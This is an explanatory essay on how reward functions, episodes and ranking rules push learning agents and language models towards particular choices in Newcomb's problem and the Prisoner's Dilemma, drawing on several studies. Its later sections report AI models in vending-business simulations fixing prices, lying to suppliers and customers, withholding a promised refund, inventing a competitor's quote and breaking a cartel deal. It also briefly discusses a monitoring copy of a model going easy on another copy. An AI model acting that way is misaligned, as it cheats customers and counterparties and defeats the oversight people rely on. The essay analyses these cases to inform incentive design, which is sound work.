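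In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight against a driver who swerves wins a point, but if both go straight, they crash and lose 10 points each. Most models nearly always swerved, but Gemma always went straight when told that the other driver was 0% similar to it. The reasoning is that a completely different driver will do the opposite, so going straight is safe. But the other driver has the same information, and if it reasons the same way, they crash.

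## How does the choice of win condition enter an artificial agent's objective?

Researchers told the language models in those experiments to maximise their own points, but the models still differed in how they tried to do it. Agents that learn from rewards can differ in the same way. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The designer's reward function sets the value of each outcome but doesn't specify whether the agent should compare acts or policies, so two agents with the same reward function can choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

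### What a reward learner does in Newcomb's problem

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on their actions. In one of their examples, the maker of a self-driving car has it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which day is which, so they treat the car the same way on both. The careful days have fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys. The maker then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars avoid risks and start cutting in front of them, so journeys get longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The maker needed to know the value of a careful policy, but the trial measured the value of careful acts by a car with no reputation for caution.

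Many learning algorithms work like the trial. A value-based learner estimates the average reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It occasionally tries the other actions to keep its estimates accurate.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy, which is the probability p that it takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. She fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are:

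One box: 10p

Two boxes: 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing however often the agent takes one box, but the agent's policy earns most when it always takes one box. Suppose the agent starts by taking one box 90% of the time. It finds that one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so it takes two boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both averages fall, but two-boxing still earns more. The agent ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could have earned 10. If it tries one box now, it gets nothing, so its experience gives it no reason to return to one-boxing.

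Bell and colleagues prove a more general result about any value-based learner that never stops trying every action, whose estimates become accurate, and that increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which here means that each action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. Some causalists think rational choices must be ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner behaves like a causalist although nobody has programmed CDT into it.

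The same learner would take one box if the predictor forecast its actual choice with 90% accuracy and the learner could not randomise unpredictably, because one-boxing would then earn far more on average. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the policy is more realistic for AI, because someone who has read an agent's source code may know the probability of each choice without knowing which one the agent will make.

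A learner that stops exploring could also settle on one box, because it never finds out that two boxes pay more. Other learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, will be waiting in the city he expects you to choose. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, and no other policy is ratifiable. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff can't follow that policy, so it never converges. In a version with unequal payoffs, agents that very gradually made their choices less random reliably learned the right mixture.

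Bell and colleagues don't establish how other kinds of learner behave, including policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models. So their results don't explain why the more capable models in the DTBench study leaned towards EDT.

### When an overseer gives the reward

In many systems, a person or another program decides how much reward an action deserves. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer, who scores each action by the expected value of its outcome. The overseer may use CDT to compute that expected value while the agent uses EDT to work out which action will score highest, or the reverse.

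Oesterheld finds that whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer can see. If she sees how much money the agent collected and scores it by that amount, her theory makes no difference, because she has nothing left to estimate. A causalist agent then takes both boxes to add $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque box, and an evidentialist agent takes only the opaque box.

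Now suppose she can't see the payout and knows only which boxes the agent took. If she follows EDT, she scores one box at 900,000 and two at 101,000. The agent's choice directly causes her score, so even a causalist agent takes one box. If she follows CDT, she scores two boxes 1,000 higher than one, so even an evidentialist agent takes both.

| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
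|---|---|---|
| Causalist agent, evidentialist overseer | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidentialist agent, causalist overseer | One box | Two boxes |

Once the agent has chosen, a causalist overseer agrees with an evidentialist that a one-boxer has probably collected far more than a two-boxer. But if she scores the agent by her estimate of what it earned, it will learn to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To teach it to take both boxes, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of its earnings.

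Developers who want the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choices therefore need her to score actions before she sees their outcomes. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. If she bases her scores on both the action and the outcome, developers need to control both her theory and the agent's. His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, so it doesn't show which theory an agent would learn in training.

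A designer could also leave the agent's decision theory alone and change its beliefs. As Neal argued, a causalist who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation has a reason to take one box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for reasonable beliefs of this kind that would lead a causalist to follow the policy that is best in advance in Newcomb-like problems generally.

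### An agent that compares policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the world and averages over the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It then judges each policy by how well the policy does under the hypothesis in the set that is worst for that policy.

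In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking one box, with an accuracy that ranges from 50% (chance) to 100%. The agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above, which is the best policy in each case. The earlier formula for the threshold, (M + K)/2M, also gives 11/20, or 55%.

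The agent learned nothing in this test, because Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its caution about worst cases also seems to have played no part, since it had no uncertainty of that kind. It did well because it calculated what each policy would earn, including the policy's effect on the prediction. Aryal and colleagues accept that an evidentialist would also take one box, but think she would do so for the wrong reason. The test can't show that her reason is wrong, because both agents would earn the same amount.

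Judging policies by their worst case is itself a win condition, and another of the researchers' experiments shows a drawback of it. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that pays out more often sometimes takes away 1,000 points. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for its world.

| | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent that knows how common risky worlds are | Bayesian agent that thinks only 1% of worlds are risky |
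|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds are risky: catastrophe rate | 4% | 4% | 65% |
| 99% of worlds are risky: median regret | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds are risky: median regret | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids most catastrophes without having to know how common risky worlds are, but it earns much less than a Bayesian agent when nearly all worlds are safe. A designer who cares about average reward and has good information would prefer the Bayesian agent.

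### The designer's choices

Some of the choices that a designer has to make favour particular answers to the two problems:

| The designer decides to | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| reward the agent's own score | One box or two, depending on what the agent compares | Defection in a single game |
| reward its lead over a rival | No rival in the usual version | Defection, even in a long match |
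| reward the joint score | Same as its own score | Cooperation |
| reward each act separately | Two boxes, if the predictor reads the policy | Defection |
| reward a whole episode | One box, if later forecasts depend on earlier choices | Cooperation with partners who reciprocate |
| reward a whole policy | One box | Cooperation with a copy |
| train it against copies | Depends on whether it compares acts or policies | Depends on whether it compares acts or policies |
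| train it against a varied population | Depends on the mix of predictors | Exploiting weak partners and cooperating with those who retaliate |
| rank agents by wins | Two boxes, unless the predictor is right more than 71% of the time | Defection or extortion |
| rank agents by average return | One box, if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time | Usually reciprocity in a long match |

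**Whose score.** Using the joint score makes no difference in Newcomb's problem because the predictor normally has nothing to gain or lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes cooperation dominant, as the rescored matrices showed. But if only one designer rewards the joint score, her agent will cooperate with everybody, as CooperateBot does, and will get nothing from a partner rewarded only for its own points.

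An episode is a stretch of play whose rewards the agent adds up. Suppose Newcomb's problem is repeated with a predictor who always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. If each round is a separate episode, the agent takes both boxes every time. If an episode continues across rounds, and the agent values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now, it takes one box when γ is above 0.001, the ratio of the $1,000 to the million. Cooperating with tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma requires a much higher γ, at least 2/3 with the customary payoffs.

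Longer episodes help only if the agent's earlier acts influence later forecasts. If the predictor reads the policy directly, the designer has to reward the policy itself. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a learner assigns values to policies and usually ends up with the one that EDT favours. Evaluating policies seems harder than comparing acts. The self-driving car's maker, for example, would have to keep each driving style in use long enough for other drivers to notice and respond. The agent could instead learn to predict the reward of any policy, including ones it hasn't tried, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

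Bell and colleagues show that a policy is ratifiable against a copy only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection does, so a value-based learner trained against copies of itself ends up defecting and getting 1 point, even though its partner always has the same policy. An agent that compared policies would cooperate and get 3.

Copies can also get stuck on a poor convention. In one of Bell and colleagues' games, two players get 2 points each if they both choose a, 1 point each if they both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because an agent gets nothing if it switches to a and its copy keeps choosing b.

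An agent trained against many different opponents learns which of them it can exploit, as Harper and colleagues' trained strategies did. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent of a varied population is a mix of predictors. Such a mix could include the mind reader who pays people for being two-boxers, so the best policy depends on which predictors are most common.

Ranking agents by wins can give a different result from ranking them by average return in Newcomb's problem, as it can in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a one-boxer and a two-boxer each face a predictor who is right with probability q, and the richer one wins. The one-boxer wins only if he finds the million and the two-boxer doesn't, which happens with probability q². He therefore wins more than half the time only if q is above about 0.707, although he is richer on average whenever q is above 0.5005. With the usual 90% predictor,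 he wins 81% of the time. With a 60% predictor, the two-boxer wins 64% of the time but receives much less on average.

### Three objectives for the same model

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave one language model, Kimi-K2, three objectives and had it write programs to play against each other. All three prompts included an instruction to maximise its final score. The payoff prompt added little more than instructions to be efficient and defend that score. Under the cooperative prompt, the model was to pursue the score as cooperatively as it could, without deceiving its opponent or harming its performance, while still defending itself against exploitation. Under the deceptive prompt, it could mislead its opponent whenever this benefited it. The three objectives therefore differed in the means they encouraged, and none was to maximise the joint score.

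The programs played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each could read the other's code. Afterwards, the model saw the results and its opponent's program and wrote a new program. It did this ten times in each of ten independent runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. A player who cares only about her own points has no reason to prefer either colour. If she wants the largest lead, a coin of her opponent's colour is worth 3 to her and one of her own colour is worth 1. If she cares about the total, a coin of her opponent's colour is worth −1.

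Another model, GPT-4o, judged what each program was trying to do:

| Objective | Typical features of the programs |
|---|---|
| Payoff | A mix of attempts to exploit the opponent and defences against it |
| Cooperative | Mostly defences, and more copying of the opponent's ideas than the other two |
| Deceptive | The most attempts at exploitation, and the only frequent use of code meant to mislead |

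Deception gained the model little, since deceptive agents didn't score much more than the agents they played. All three types of agent did best against cooperative opponents, but payoff and deceptive agents exploited them only moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. Later programs also read each other's code much less than the first ones did, because the model could respond to what it had already seen when it wrote them.

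Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which agents with above-average scores become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff agents always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on which agents were common at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while cooperating in the Coin Game requires planning moves around a grid.

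These results come from one model with ten runs per pairing, so small differences in payoff could change which populations are stable. The model's training data also probably included a lot of writing about tit for tat.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave models a longer task in Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its score is its final bank balance. The leaderboard averages this score over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

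Anthropic quotes the prompt's win condition in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026: the model would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.20, held by Gemini 3 Pro.

Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 also fixed prices, deceived other players, took advantage of a desperate player, and lied to suppliers and customers. It told one player that it and another seller were charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and asked the player to charge similar prices because "It benefits us all." Futurism reports that the price-fixing happened in Arena mode.

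In another case, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. In its written reasoning, it considered telling her falsely that the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest and likely to bring more emails. It considered ignoring her, then paying her because answering her would cost more than $3.50, and then leaned towards keeping the money because "every dollar matters". Anthropic agrees that answering emails had a real cost, because every action took simulated time. The refund would have lowered its score by $3.50, while breaking the promise would have lowered it only if it led to complaints or lost sales.

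Anthropic isn't sure how much the wording of the prompt contributed. It advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success. Measuring the wording's effect would require giving the same model the same business to run with a different prompt.

Later models have not followed a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. The company found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also did worse on the benchmark.

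The next model, Fable 5, used these tactics again. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate his prices, and it made up a lower quote from a rival supplier while bargaining. It was the only model to start price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

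In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in Arena. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to agree not to sell below $2.15. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If customers always bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents a bottle instead of 65, but it would make all the sales instead of a third of them.

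The reports seem to disagree about who won because Opus 5 earned the most on its own, but Sol won the contest against rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed explains that this was its average over five solo runs, which put it at the top of the leaderboard. In the contest, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. One contest is too little evidence to say which model competes better.

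### When cooperation harms someone else

The vending machines show why a designer shouldn't always reward the joint score. If the sellers had kept to $2.15 when competition would have brought the price close to $1.50, customers would have paid up to 65 cents more for each bottle. Keeping to the higher price is the cooperative outcome for the sellers, so rewarding their combined balance would amount to rewarding a cartel. In the original story about the prisoners, too, joint silence is best for the pair but leaves the prosecutor with only a lesser charge.

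An agent that is generous to everyone it deals with can also fail the person it works for. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training models to be "naively prosocial" is often not enough. An agent that manages someone's money shouldn't give it away without permission, and one that negotiates contracts shouldn't settle for a compromise when it could get a better deal. They think cooperation between agents should come from incentives that benefit both sides, as it does in repeated games.

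That argument supports rewarding an agent for its own user's payoff. But Opus 4.6 had such a goal when it lied about the refund, so the objective must also limit how the agent pursues that payoff. The cooperative prompt in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment is one attempt at such a limit, but it protects only the opponent. Sellers can form a cartel without deceiving or harming one another, so an agent could follow that prompt and still fix prices.

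A designer could include customers in the joint score, but overcharging would then lower the total only if the higher price stopped some people from buying. If a customer pays 65 cents more, the seller gains what the customer loses, and the total stays the same. A designer who objects to overcharging as such would have to give more weight to the customers' money than to the sellers', or forbid price-fixing.

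Sometimes the designer wants cooperation to fail, as in Anthropic's example of one copy of a model monitoring another. If the monitor were lenient, both copies could benefit, but the people relying on the monitor would be worse off. A developer might therefore reward the monitor for each real problem it finds, even though rewarding a player for getting ahead of the other would be a poor choice in most other settings.

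Leaderboards raise the same problem. Vending-Bench counts only the final balance, so a model ranks lower if it gives up money by refusing to join a cartel. A developer who chose between models by balance alone would have preferred Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.6 lied and fixed prices. Andon Labs' results don't show that Opus 4.8 earned less because it behaved better, and Opus 5 later earned more than both.
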